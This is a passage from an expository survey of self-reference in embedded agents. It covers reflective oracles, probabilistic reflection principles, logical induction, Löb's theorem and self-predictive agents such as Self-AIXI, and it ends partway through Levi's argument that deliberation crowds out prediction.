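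The revision of the first table depends on how each machine's entry in the second table compares with the threshold in the query. The revised probability of a yes is 1 if the entry is higher than the threshold and 0 if it is lower. If they are equal, any probability is allowed.

Revising the second table means looking one step ahead in each machine's computation. A machine about to output 0 or 1 gets that output as its value. If the next step is an ordinary calculation, the machine gets the value of the state that follows. If the next step is a coin toss or a call to the oracle, the machine gets the average of the values of the possible next states. For an oracle call, the weights in that average come from the first table.

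The rule sometimes permits many revisions, but the permitted ones always form a convex set, and limits of permitted revisions are permitted too. Ky Fan's extension of Kakutani's theorem to spaces with infinitely many dimensions applies to the tables. It guarantees that some pair of tables is among its own permitted revisions. The first table of this pair describes a reflective oracle.

We still need to check that the second table describes what the machines do. Following a machine for more and more steps shows that its entry is at least the probability that it outputs 1, and at most the probability that it doesn't output 0. If the machine is certain to halt with one of these outputs, the two bounds are equal. For a machine that loops forever, the one-step rule requires only that its value now equal its value at the next step, so any number satisfies it. The oracle can therefore use any cutoff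 for machines that never halt.

### Approximating the oracle

The proof gives no way to find the tables. Leike and colleagues found one, and showed that some reflective oracle is limit-computable.

The algorithm lists all possible queries. At stage k it considers only the first k queries and rounds the oracle's answer probabilities to multiples of 1/2ᵏ, which leaves a finite number of candidate oracles. At stage 3, for example, each of the three queries has nine possible probabilities, so there are 729 candidates.

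The algorithm tests a candidate by running the machines in these queries for up to k steps. It abandons any run that takes longer or that calls the oracle about a query further down the list, and it allows for rounding error in the oracle's answers. Its estimates of what a machine outputs can therefore be too low but never too high. A candidate fails if these estimates already show that it breaks one of the two conditions. If it passes, the algorithm moves to the next stage and looks for a finer candidate that nearly agrees with it. If there is none, it goes back and tries another candidate.

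The search can't fail altogether, because a reflective oracle exists and its rounded values pass at every stage. The algorithm returns to any given stage only finitely many times, because each candidate has finitely many refinements. Its choice at each stage therefore eventually stops changing, although an observer can't tell when this has happened. The sequence of choices converges to a reflective oracle.

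Wyeth and colleagues extended this result to larger alphabets. They also showed that some reflective oracles aren't limit-computable. If a machine never halts, an oracle can complete it in any way, so the oracle's cutoffs can encode any sequence of probabilities, however complicated.

### What an embedded agent can do with one

An agent with a reflective oracle can choose between two actions without simulating itself. Suppose it expects a payoff of 0.75 from action 1 and 1.0 from action 0, on a scale from 0 to 1. Fallenstein and colleagues define a machine that outputs 1 with probability (payoff of action 1 − payoff of action 0 + 1)/2, which is 0.375 here. The agent queries the oracle about whether this probability is greater than 1/2. The answer is no, so the agent takes action 0. If the payoffs are equal, the oracle may randomize, which does no harm. The method still works if the payoffs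 depend on other programs that are predicting the agent.

The oracle also lets a predictor belong to the class of hypotheses it considers, and Leike and colleagues use this to address the grain of truth problem for agents that predict one another. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* gets a similar result with a different oracle. Its agents use a mixture of predictions over many possible universes, including universes that contain agents using the same mixture. The paper proves that the self-consistent oracle they need exists.

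Kusum uses this closure to show that a predictor can learn a partial rule. Suppose that every second bit of a sequence repeats the bit before it, and that the other bits follow no computable pattern. The unnormalized form of Solomonoff's universal predictor, the standard ideal method for predicting sequences, can fail to learn this rule. Kusum constructs a hypothesis that applies the rule to every second bit and copies the predictor's forecasts for the rest. Because the hypothesis uses those forecasts, it would normally be outside the predictor's hypothesis class, but a reflective oracle allows the class to include it.

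The predictor's total surprise can then exceed that of this hypothesis by at most a fixed number of bits, which depends on the length of the program that describes the rule. The two make identical forecasts for the unpatterned bits, so the whole difference comes from the bits that follow the rule. If the limit is 50 bits, the predictor's total surprise at those bits is at most 50 bits, even after a billion of them. The limit holds for every sequence that follows the rule, including a record of the predictor's own behavior. Such an agent could therefore learn a regularity in its behavior without being able to predict the rest.

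### Where the oracle gives no definite answer

The oracle's random answer doesn't help a forecaster predict the contrarian machine's next output. The answer isn't false, since Fallenstein and colleagues read yes as "at least 1/2" and no as "at most 1/2", and both are true when the probability is exactly 1/2.

This ignorance is necessary because the machine always outputs the opposite of the answer it receives, so anyone who could see that answer would know the output in advance. A forecaster who asks the oracle the same question gets a fresh coin toss, which matches the machine's output only half the time. *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (2026) makes the related point that reflective oracles change the model of computation and that ordinary randomization doesn't make it possible to predict every next move exactly.

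The agents also all need to use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify for separate players, but reasonable for an agent that predicts itself, such as the version of Self-AIXI they construct.

The biggest gap in this view is computing power. Leike and colleagues use a diagonal argument to show that no program can compute a reflective oracle. Suppose a program could calculate, to within 1/3, the probability that the oracle answers yes. A new contrarian could run this program on the question about itself instead of calling the oracle, then output 0 if the calculated probability was above 1/2 and 1 otherwise.

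This machine never tosses a coin or calls the oracle, so it outputs the same bit every time. A reflective oracle must therefore answer the question about it with certainty, which makes the true probability of a yes either 0 or 1. An estimate within 1/3 is accurate enough to tell which. The machine then outputs the opposite of the oracle's answer, which is impossible. Randomizing avoids the original contradiction, but it requires an oracle that no computer can fully implement.

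Leaving aside how much computation each stage takes, an agent with limited time can stop the search of Leike and colleagues at some stage, but its provisional answers may be wrong, and it can't tell which ones. A contrarian machine with enough time to repeat the search can still defeat the agent's predictions, unless they depend on coin tosses that the machine can't see.

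## Beliefs about one's own beliefs and proofs

Reflective oracles grew out of an earlier attempt to get around Tarski's theorem. In the 1930s Alfred Tarski proved that a consistent theory able to refer to its own sentences can't define which of them are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth* explains that defining truth for a language takes resources the language itself lacks.

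The proof uses the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true." If a theory includes basic arithmetic, we can number its sentences, and its formulas can refer to them by number. If the theory also had a formula that picked out exactly the true sentences, we could write the liar sentence in it, and that sentence would be true if and only if it was not true.

Logicians usually respond to the liar paradox in one of two ways. Some discuss the truth of a language's sentences only in a richer language, whose own sentences need a still richer one. Others leave some sentences undefined, meaning neither true nor false. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) quotes the objection that, under the second approach, the language can't express which of its sentences are undefined, and many harmless sentences about the language itself end up undefined along with the liar sentence. In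 the draft, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proposed giving every sentence a probability instead.

### Certainty about open intervals

Suppose an agent gives a probability to every sentence of a language that includes a symbol P for the agent's own probabilities. Its probabilities are coherent if we can weight the possible worlds so that each sentence's probability is the total weight of the worlds where it is true. Contradictions then get probability 0 and tautologies get 1.

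An agent with exact self-knowledge would be certain that its probability for a sentence lies between two numbers exactly when it does. The *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* shows why this is impossible, using a sentence G that reads "My probability for G is below 1." If the agent's probability for G is below 1, the agent is certain of that and therefore certain of G, so its probability for G is 1, a contradiction. If its probability for G is 1, the agent is certain that this probability is below 1, so it is below 1, which is also a contradiction.

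Christiano and his colleagues kept only one direction of this requirement. For every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

This is their reflection principle. The interval from a to b is open, so it excludes its endpoints. An agent whose probability for rain is 0.7 is certain that this probability lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and also between 0.6999 and 0.7001, but it doesn't have to be certain that the probability is exactly 0.7.

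Yudkowsky (2013), in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, tests the principle on the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." If the agent assigns it a probability of 0.2, the principle makes the agent certain that this probability is below 0.3. The agent is then certain that the statement is true, so it should have assigned 1. If the agent assigns 0.4, it is certain that the statement is false, so it should have assigned 0. The same reasoning rules out every probability except 0.3.

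Exact self-knowledge would rule out 0.3 as well, because an agent that knew its probability was exactly 0.3 would know that the statement was false. But any open interval that contains 0.3 also contains numbers on both sides of it, so the principle never makes the agent certain whether its probability is below 0.3. The agent can consistently give a 30 percent chance that its probability is below 0.3, and it is certain that its probability is above 0.2999.

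The agent's remaining uncertainty about its own probability is smaller than any positive fraction. Christiano and his colleagues concluded that Tarski's limit comes, in a sense, from requiring complete certainty and therefore infinite precision. They used Kakutani's theorem to prove that coherent probabilities satisfying the principle exist.

The contradiction returns if the agent is certain that it satisfies the principle. The principle requires it to give G, "My probability for G is below 1," a probability of 1. An agent certain of the principle could reason that if its probability for G were below 1, it would be certain of G, and its probability would be 1 after all. It would conclude that its probability is 1, which makes G false, and it would have to give G a probability of 0, contradicting the 1 that the principle requires. So an agent can have nearly perfect knowledge of each of its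 probabilities, but it can't be certain of the general rule that gives it this knowledge.

No program can compute such probabilities. If one could, we could run it on any arithmetical sentence until its estimate ruled out either 0 or 1. Provable sentences have probability 1 and refutable ones have probability 0, so this would separate all the provable sentences from all the refutable ones, which no program can do.

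But some probabilities of this kind are limit-computable. Sam Eisenstat and a co-author constructed an example in *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*. Their procedure first checks whether the underlying theory can prove that the procedure will not output some particular finite pattern. If it finds such a proof, it outputs that pattern, as a contrarian machine would. A sound theory therefore has no such proof, and the procedure goes on to compute probabilities that satisfy the principle. However, this construction also leaves the theory unable to prove anything useful about the probabilities.

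### Alice's promotion

*Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2016) gives an everyday example of the same conflict. Alice's insecure boss will promote her only if she lacks confidence, and she is no good at pretending. She will get the promotion if and only if her degree of belief that she will get it is below 1/2. If Alice always knows her own degrees of belief exactly, she cannot have a coherent degree of belief about the promotion. Any value below 1/2 would make her certain that she will get it, and any value of 1/2 or higher would make her certain that she won't.

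The 2013 principle resolves this by giving up exact self-knowledge. The philosopher Michael Caie argued the same year that coherence might have to go instead. A standard argument for coherence is that for any incoherent set of beliefs, some coherent set is more accurate in every possible world. Caie objected that Alice should consider only the worlds that could be actual if she held the beliefs in question. We can measure inaccuracy by adding up the squared errors of her two beliefs:

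| Belief in promotion | Belief in no promotion | What happens | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | promoted | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | not promoted | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1 | not promoted | 0.25 |

No pair of beliefs does better than the last one, yet it is incoherent, because its two probabilities add up to 1.5.

Campbell-Moore rejects Caie's criterion. She shows that it can also require negative degrees of belief, ignorance of one's own beliefs, and different degrees of belief in logically equivalent sentences. Its requirements also depend on how one measures inaccuracy. She suggests that Alice should judge a set of beliefs by its expected accuracy, calculated from her current beliefs. If Alice currently gives each outcome a probability of 1/2, the incoherent pair has an expected error of 0.75 and the coherent pair 0.5, so she has no reason to switch.

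This seems the better standard. Caie's criterion selects the beliefs that would have the best effect on Alice's accuracy, and these may not be the beliefs her evidence supports. Similarly, forecasters who can influence the outcome can be tempted to make an incorrect forecast, because it sometimes scores better than a correct one.

Caie makes a similar proposal for betting arguments, on which beliefs are irrational if they commit a person to a sure loss. Suppose Alice will buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if she gets the promotion, at a price equal to her degree of belief. If her price is below 50 cents, a bookmaker buys the ticket and she gets the promotion. If it is 50 cents or more, the bookmaker sells her the ticket and she doesn't. She loses at least 50 cents either way. Campbell-Moore concludes that Alice shouldn't bet according to her beliefs in this case.

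She also develops versions of probability theory that give Alice a range of probabilities instead of a single number. One version drops the rule that "A or not A" always has probability 1. In *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, she keeps a principle of introspection by restating it with a separate truth predicate.

Lacking exact self-knowledge may do less harm than many philosophers have assumed. *Knowledge of Our Own Beliefs* argues that even a gross failure to know what one believes need not lead to a sure loss. Uncertainty about one's beliefs can also be an advantage, for example to people who suspect they have an implicit bias and want to allow for it.

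### The button that nobody presses

Benja Fallenstein found a problem with the 2013 principle that doesn't involve a liar-like sentence. An agent has to press a button once, on any day, and there is no last day. It presses the button today only if it assigns a probability below 99 percent to pressing it later. Its probabilities satisfy the reflection principle and don't change from day to day, though the set of later days it considers does.

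Suppose that today the agent's probability of pressing the button later is below 99 percent. Pressing the button after tomorrow is one way of pressing it after today, so tomorrow's probability must also be below 99 percent, and the agent will press the button tomorrow. By the reflection principle, the agent is certain today that tomorrow's probability is below 99 percent, and therefore that it will press the button tomorrow. This contradicts the assumption. So every day the agent is at least 99 percent sure that it will press the button later, and it never presses it.

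Coherence doesn't prevent this, because no finite number of days without a press refutes the claim that one is still to come. Reflective oracles allow the same failure. A program that searches for the day of the press never halts, so the oracle may give any answer about it.

A deadline removes the problem. If day 30 is the last day, then on that day the agent assigns zero probability to pressing the button later, so it presses it. Yet the paradox does not seem to be just a product of infinite time, because a person can see at once, even with no deadline, that someone who always waits for tomorrow will never press the button. The agent is wrong about what it will do even though its beliefs about its own beliefs are accurate to any precision.

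### A market that prices its own prices

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a program whose beliefs about itself improve day by day. The paper treats the program's beliefs as prices in a market for shares in mathematical sentences, including sentences about those prices. A share pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents represents a probability of 0.7.

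Each day a slow process publishes more theorems. Traders are programs that read the prices and place orders, and they must run in time polynomial in the day number. A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. For example, if the market priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy a share every day and gain 50 cents a day once the theorem appeared. A logical inductor is a market that no such trader can exploit.

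Garrabrant and colleagues construct a logical inductor by running more traders each day, keeping each within a budget, and adding up their orders. On day n, the program picks prices at which the combined orders can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars, so the total gain always stays below $1. Such prices exist by Brouwer's theorem as long as the orders vary continuously with the prices.

This condition is essential when the market prices a liar-like sentence such as "The price of this sentence is below 50 cents." If a trader bought below 50 cents and sold at 50 cents or above, the market could not settle at any price, for the same reason that the threshold machine in the previous section has no correct forecast. Continuity means a sufficiently small change in the price hardly affects a trader's orders. Like the open intervals of 2013, it limits how precisely anyone can respond to the agent's probabilities.

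Several theorems about self-knowledge follow, including one about the market's own prices. Suppose a program can quickly write out a list of sentences, one for each day, and consider the claim that the day's sentence has a price between 60 and 70 cents. The market prices this claim at nearly $1 if the sentence's price is inside the range by more than a small margin, and at nearly nothing if it is outside by more than the margin. Both the margin and the error in the claim's price shrink toward zero over time. The theorem guarantees nothing about the claim's price when the sentence's price is within the margin of either end of the range. In this respect, the margin resembles Williamson's margin for error.

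A second theorem covers liar-like sentences. Let the sentence for day n be "This sentence's price on day n is below 80 cents." Once traders have learned the pattern, they buy the share if its price is below 80 cents and sell it otherwise. The price converges to 80 cents, and gets so close that no trader can profit from which side of 80 cents it is on.

Each of these sentences is still either true or false, and anyone who computes the day's price to enough decimal places can tell which. As the days pass, the proportion of true sentences keeps returning to around 80 percent. If 80 percent are true, a forecast of 0.8 gives an average surprise of about 0.72 bits per sentence. Someone with enough computing power to work out the exact prices would have no surprise. The contradiction has again become a measurable loss, caused by limited computing power rather than chance.

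Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that a logical inductor comes to trust its later beliefs. Its price for a sentence today approaches its estimate of the price on a later day, so in the limit it doesn't expect the price to rise. Philosophers call a similar requirement on rational agents Reflection, and they disagree about whether betting arguments support it. According to *Reflection, Introspection, and Book* (Zollman and Dorst, 2024), the dispute depends on whether agents who are unsure of their own degrees of belief can be relied on to act on them.

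This trust also holds conditionally. If an inductor assumes that it will later price a sentence above 95 cents, it gives the sentence a probability of at least about 0.95 now, even if it currently thinks the sentence unlikely. But the assumption has to be slightly imprecise. One example is the sentence "In a year my price for this will be below 50 cents." An inductor that assumes its later price will be exactly 50 cents can work out that the sentence is false, so it shouldn't defer to that price. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes this as the present reasoner outperforming its later self because it has high-precision access to the later beliefs. If the inductor assumes only that the later price will be extremely close to 50 cents, it gives the sentence a probability of about 0.5.

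All these theorems concern the long run. They guarantee nothing about any particular day, because the market would still be a logical inductor if we set every price on day 23 to zero. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the known bounds on how fast the beliefs improve are poor and that the algorithm is impractical. An agent that runs for only a thousand days can't conclude from these results that it knows its own beliefs.

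### Trusting one's own proofs

Suppose an agent acts only if it can prove that the action is safe, and it wants to hand its work to a successor that follows the same rule. It would like to prove in advance that whatever the successor proves is true.

Löb's theorem prevents this if both agents use the same theory. The theorem applies to Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers) and to stronger theories. Such a theory can prove "If p is provable in this theory, then p is true" only if it can also prove p. For example, a theory that could prove "If 2 + 2 = 5 is provable in this theory, then 2 + 2 = 5" would also prove that 2 + 2 = 5.

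The proof uses a sentence L that reads "If L is provable, then p." If L is provable, the theory can also prove that L is provable, and from the two it can prove p. So the theory proves that if L is provable, p is provable. By assumption it also proves that if p is provable, p is true. Together these give "If L is provable, then p," which is L. The theory therefore proves L, so it can also prove that L is provable, and p follows.

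A theory can prove the soundness only of weaker theories. Yudkowsky pointed out that if an agent designed its successors in the most obvious way, each successor would therefore have to use weaker mathematics than its predecessor. He noted that the 2013 principle hadn't yet removed this obstacle, partly because nobody had a computable version of it.

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) showed that Löb's theorem still holds when an agent trusts only proofs short enough for it to find. Let p(k) be a claim about the number k. Suppose that a theory proves, for all k at once, that if p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, then p(k) is true. The theory then proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

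Critch follows the steps above and counts the characters each one needs. In a well-designed proof system, the extra length grows only about as fast as the logarithm of k, because writing k takes about that many digits (20 binary digits for a million). Once k is large enough, the whole argument fits within the limit.

An agent can therefore settle its own behavior by proving what it will do. Suppose a delivery robot looks for a proof of at most k characters that it will turn left, turns left if it finds one, and otherwise goes straight. The robot's code makes it easy to prove that the robot turns left if such a proof exists. By Critch's theorem, the robot therefore finds a proof and turns left whenever k is large enough, even though the search looks circular.

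Critch uses a version with two programs, each of which cooperates if it can prove that the other will. Both programs cooperate, but when he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the programs would do, none of them at first gave a correct answer with a valid argument.

A length limit does help when the claim and the limit are both fixed. The theory can check every text of at most k characters and confirm that none is a proof of p, unless p is provable. But with an alphabet of 50 symbols and a limit of 100 characters, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ texts to check. Critch's theorem rules out replacing these checks with one general proof that covers every limit, except where the theory can prove the claims anyway for all large k.

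Logical inductors avoid the obstacle because they don't need to prove that they are trustworthy. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, an inductor working from its axioms learns to give a probability close to 1 to the claim that no proof of at most f(n) symbols derives a contradiction from them. This holds for any computable function f, even one that grows too fast for the inductor to ever check all the proofs. But its probability that no proof of any length derives a contradiction converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1.

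## The view that an agent need only model its policy

To plan, an agent has to know what it will do, but not what is going on inside it. Several researchers who build on Hutter's AIXI therefore give the agent a model of its policy but not of its internal state.

A thermostat's policy is much easier to describe than its physical state. The state includes the position and motion of every atom in it, which is far more than any thermostat could store, and these change constantly. The policy is "turn the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21," which fits on one line and stays the same. Breuer's theorem and the switch-counting argument concern states. A policy covers infinitely many possible histories, but the agent's program already produces the action the policy specifies for each one, so a description of the policy never has to be much longer than the program.

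An agent can also learn its policy without inspecting its internal workings, because its past actions are part of the history it observes. Its policy is all it needs to know about itself for planning, as long as the world responds only to what it does. Two robots with different circuits that always act alike can then expect the same rewards in the same environment. This no longer holds if the world also responds to the circuits, as when a buyer inspects a robot's wiring before making an offer.

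### A choice that depends on the next one

Suppose a delivery robot has to choose between the main road and a shortcut. The main road always earns 6 points. The shortcut passes a charging point, where the robot has a second choice. If it charges, it finishes its round and earns 10 points. If it drives on, its battery runs out and it earns 2.

AIXI would plan backward. Charging is the better second choice, so AIXI would value the shortcut at 10 points and take it. A self-predicting robot instead estimates what it will do at the charging point. If it predicts that it will charge with probability 0.3, the shortcut is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4 points, and the robot takes the main road. If the predicted probability is 0.9, the shortcut is worth 9.2 points, and the robot takes it.

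People who keep no biscuits in the house because they expect to eat too many are reasoning like the robot with the low forecast. Planning backward assumes that every later choice will be the best one, which is a mistake for anyone who can expect to choose badly.

Self-prediction can also reduce computation. AIXI has to find the best action at every point it might reach, and with two actions and two possible observations per step, there are about a trillion 20-step histories. A self-predicting robot compares options only for the present step, and could estimate each option's value by simulating a few hundred likely futures.

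### Self-AIXI

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) defines an agent of this kind called Self-AIXI. Like AIXI, it has a mixture of environments, ξ, but it also has a mixture of policies that it might be following, ζ. Each environment and policy starts with a prior weight, and Bayes' rule shifts weight toward those that predict well. The agent updates ξ on observations and rewards, and ζ on its own actions.

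After a history h, Self-AIXI takes the action a that maximizes Q(h, a). Q(h, a) is the future reward it expects if it takes a now and then acts as ζ predicts, in an environment that behaves as ξ predicts. Later rewards count for less than earlier ones.

For example, the robot might give a weight of 1/8 to the hypothesis that it always charges at the charging point, and 7/8 to the hypothesis that it charges there 20 percent of the time. Its forecast of charging is then 1/8 × 1 + 7/8 × 0.2 = 0.3. Charging once raises the first weight to 5/12 and the forecast to about 0.53. The value of the shortcut rises from 4.4 to about 6.3 points, which is more than the value of the main road.

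Small improvements like this add up. The agent always chooses an action that it estimates to be at least as good as the average of the actions ζ predicted. That choice enters the history, ζ learns to predict such choices, and the agent's estimates for earlier steps also improve.

Catt and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the value Self-AIXI achieves approaches AIXI's. Once ζ predicts the agent accurately, picking the best action can't improve much on what ζ predicted, and an agent that can gain little by changing any single action is close to optimal overall. They also compare practical approximations of the two agents in five environments. Self-AIXI's approximation did better in three and equally well in the other two.

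### Putting the agent's own policy in the class

The theorem assumes that Self-AIXI's actual policy is one of the policies in ζ, which is a grain-of-truth assumption about the agent itself. Catt and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation of their result because they don't construct a class of policies that satisfies it.

Adding the policy to the class doesn't work, because Self-AIXI's policy depends on ζ and adding the policy changes ζ. This may change what the agent does, in which case the class contains the old policy instead of the new one. Starting with all computable policies doesn't work either, because no program can compute the resulting mixture, so the policy of an agent that relies on it is generally outside the class.

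*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* fills the gap with a reflective oracle, which may randomize its answer where a definite one would contradict itself. The class now contains every policy that a program with access to the oracle can carry out. Such a program can compute ζ's forecasts to any precision and use the oracle to compare actions, so it can carry out Self-AIXI's policy, which therefore belongs to the class.

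Wyeth and colleagues prove this in two versions. In the first, an ordinary program must be able to approximate ξ to any chosen precision. No program can list all the environments that meet this condition, so ξ can't be a mixture of all of them. The second version removes this restriction by giving the environments access to the oracle as well.

Wyeth and colleagues also found a mistake in one of Catt and colleagues' 2023 formulas. It weights the policies by the evidence available before the action being considered, ignoring what the action itself would reveal. This can change a decision. Suppose the robot is equally likely to be careful or reckless. Careful robots take the shortcut 10 percent of the time and always charge, while reckless ones take it 90 percent of the time and charge 20 percent of the time. If the robot ignores what taking the shortcut would reveal, it expects to charge with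 probability 0.6 and values the shortcut at 6.8 points. If it takes that evidence into account, it is 90 percent likely to be reckless, expects to charge with probability 0.28, and values the shortcut at about 4.2 points. Philosophers call the first approach causal and the second evidential. Wyeth and colleagues think Catt and colleagues intended the second, since the rest of the 2023 paper fits it.

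### Actions the agent never takes

The convergence theorem also needs Self-AIXI to be "sensible off-policy." Roughly, this means that the gap between the best possible value and the value ζ predicts is not much larger after an arbitrary action than after the actions the agent normally takes.

The robot with a forecast of 0.3 violates this condition. It takes the main road every day and correctly predicts that it will, so it never finds out that it would charge if it reached the charging point. The hypothesis that it always charges is true and has a weight of 1/8, but the robot never gets evidence that would raise that weight. It earns 6 points a day when it could earn 10. A self-model can correctly predict everything an agent does and still predict poorly what the agent would do in situations it never reaches.

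According to Wyeth and colleagues, nobody has shown that the condition holds for any combination of policy and environment classes. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* reports that it fails for Solomonoff mixtures, the natural choice for a universal agent. The paper avoids relying on the condition by having agents plan further ahead over time, but this brings back the planning that self-prediction was meant to replace.

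Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, remove the condition by adding random exploration. At each step, their version of Self-AIXI picks a random action with a small fixed probability. The robot will then sometimes take the shortcut, charge, and learn that it charges. They prove that, given a grain of truth, the agent's value eventually stays within a small margin of the best possible value. The margin depends on the exploration rate, because the agent never stops exploring. There is no bound on how long the agent takes to reach that margin.

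Kim and Lee also describe an agent called AIQI that models even less of itself. It has no separate model of its policy or its environment and predicts only the rewards that will follow each action. Suppose that a reward one step later counts for 90 percent as much, and that AIQI has to come within 0.1 of the best value on a scale from 0 to 1. Their theorem then allows exploration on at most one step in 1,000. AIQI still faces self-reference because its future rewards depend on its later actions. Its hypotheses must therefore include the true distribution of rewards under its own policy, and Kim and Lee again use a reflective oracle to ensure this.

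Exploration can also be fatal. For example, a robot that tries every action now and then will eventually try driving off a bridge. An earlier result showed that agents that achieve optimality in every environment are certain to die, which is partly why Catt and colleagues chose a weaker goal.

### One model for actions and observations

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world, while the embedded Bayesian agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* combine them. Each of their hypotheses is a whole universe that generates both the agent's actions and its observations. The mixture of these universes predicts the agent's next action and, for each action, what the agent will observe. Both actions and observations update the mixture's weights.

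The agent's actions are therefore evidence about its surroundings, especially about agents that resemble it. Meulemans and colleagues expect such resemblance because agents can have a common origin, like two copies of one AI model or animals that share genes, or can independently arrive at the same solution to a problem.

The prisoner's dilemma illustrates the consequences. Each of two players gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. A player who treats the other's choice as independent of their own expects exactly 1 point more from defecting, however likely the other is to cooperate. If the player instead believes that both will make the same choice with probability s, cooperating is worth 2s points and defecting 3 − 2s, so cooperating is better when s is above 3/4. Causal decision theorists reject this reasoning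 because the player's choice does not affect the other's choice.

Linking the two sets of beliefs can also speed up learning. Suppose a robot thinks that it and another robot are each equally likely to be cautious or bold, and that there is a 90 percent chance that they are alike. It gives "both cautious" a probability of 0.45, where separate beliefs would give it 0.25. The robot's total excess surprise is at most log₂ of one over the prior probability of the true combination. Linking the beliefs lowers this bound from 2 bits to about 1.15 if both robots are cautious, but raises it to about 4.3 bits if one is cautious and the other bold. Meulemans and colleagues note that such bounds can be loose, but they prove that linked predictions do at least as well on average if the agent's prior correctly describes how often each universe occurs. They also show that Solomonoff's prior always links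 agent and environment, because it favors universes with short descriptions, and two copies of one program take less space to describe than two different programs.

All this again requires the mixture to contain the agent's actual universe. A reflective oracle can ensure this, and so can the oracle that Meulemans and colleagues construct. Their oracle answers questions about the forecasts of a single mixture, the reflective universal inductor, rather than about individual programs.

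The two constructions differ in how they treat programs that never halt. A reflective oracle arbitrarily assigns their missing probability to the possible outputs, whereas the inductor leaves it out, as Solomonoff's original predictor does. The tradeoff is that the inductor requires all agents to share one prior. It also limits the number of queries a program can make for each bit it outputs, so agents can plan only a finite number of steps ahead.

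### Rules that cover only some actions

An agent's model of its own policy can be incomplete. A robot may know that it always charges when its battery is below 10 percent but not know which way it will turn at the next junction.

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy formalized such partial knowledge as an incomplete model, the set of all probability distributions compatible with what one knows. The set is convex, so it includes every mixture of its members. For a prediction about a single bit, the set is an interval of probabilities. "I always charge" gives the single value 1, "I charge at least 90 percent of the time" gives the interval from 0.9 to 1, and knowing nothing gives the interval from 0 to 1. Kosoy constructed a forecaster that can learn from any suitable countable family of incomplete models. Its predictions converge to every model in the family that is true of the data.

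Kusum proves a similar result for the universal predictor with a reflective oracle, and bounds its errors. Let dₜ be the distance between the forecast at step t and the interval that the rule allows, so that dₜ is 0 if the forecast is inside. Then for every process that obeys the rule,

E[Σ dₜ²] ≤ (K + C) ln 2 / 2.

Here E is the expected value, K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the ends of the intervals, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on the rule. If K + C is 50, the expected sum of squared errors is at most about 17.3, even over an infinite future. The expected number of predictions that miss the interval by more than 0.1 is therefore at most about 1,730.

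Like Kusum's earlier argument about copied bits, the proof compares the predictor with a corrected version of itself, whose total surprise can be lower by only a fixed number of bits. The corrected version replaces any forecast outside the interval with the nearest end of the interval. Each replacement lowers the expected surprise by an amount that grows at least as fast as the square of the error, so the squares can't add up to more than the bound.

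In the copied-bit case, a sequence might begin 11 00 00 11 00. At odd positions, where the bits are arbitrary, the interval runs from 0 to 1, so no forecast counts as an error. At even positions, the interval contains only the value of the previous bit, so a forecast that gives the correct bit a probability of 0.8 has an error of 0.2. Since the squared errors have a finite sum, the probability of the correct bit must approach 1 at even positions, regardless of the bits at odd positions.

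Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane constructed the sequence on which ordinary Solomonoff induction fails to learn this rule. Its odd bits depend on the predictor's own forecasts, much as a contrarian machine's outputs do. At infinitely many even positions, the predictor's probability for the correct bit is below 1 by at least a fixed amount. Its probabilities for the next bit can sum to less than 1 because some of its programs never output another bit. Rescaling these probabilities to sum to 1 lets the predictor learn every computable rule that fixes certain bits exactly. It is an open question whether rescaling also works for the ordinary predictor when rules give only probabilities, but Kusum's theorem covers such rules for the reflective predictor.

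The theorem applies only to statements that hold without exception. If the robot occasionally fails to charge at low battery, the theorem no longer applies to "I always charge," but it can still apply to "I charge with probability at least 0.99."

### Predicting a choice while making it

All these agents can assign probabilities to the actions they are about to choose. Some philosophers hold that a deliberating agent can't do this. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that a decision theory should contain no probabilities for the options under consideration, and Isaac Levi defended the same view with the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". The objection applies only to the options an agent is choosing among now, so the agent could still predict what it will do next week.

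One of Levi's arguments starts from an agent that is certain it will choose rationally. Suppose Anna is certain of this about herself and works out that tea would be better than coffee. She is then certain that she won't have coffee. But Levi holds that an option she is certain not to take isn't open to her, so she has nothing left to choose between.

Another argument treats probabilities as betting prices. If Anna hardly cares which drink she has, she should pay almost $10 for a ticket that pays $10 if she has tea, because she can buy the ticket and then have tea. So her price doesn't measure how likely she was to choose tea before the offer.

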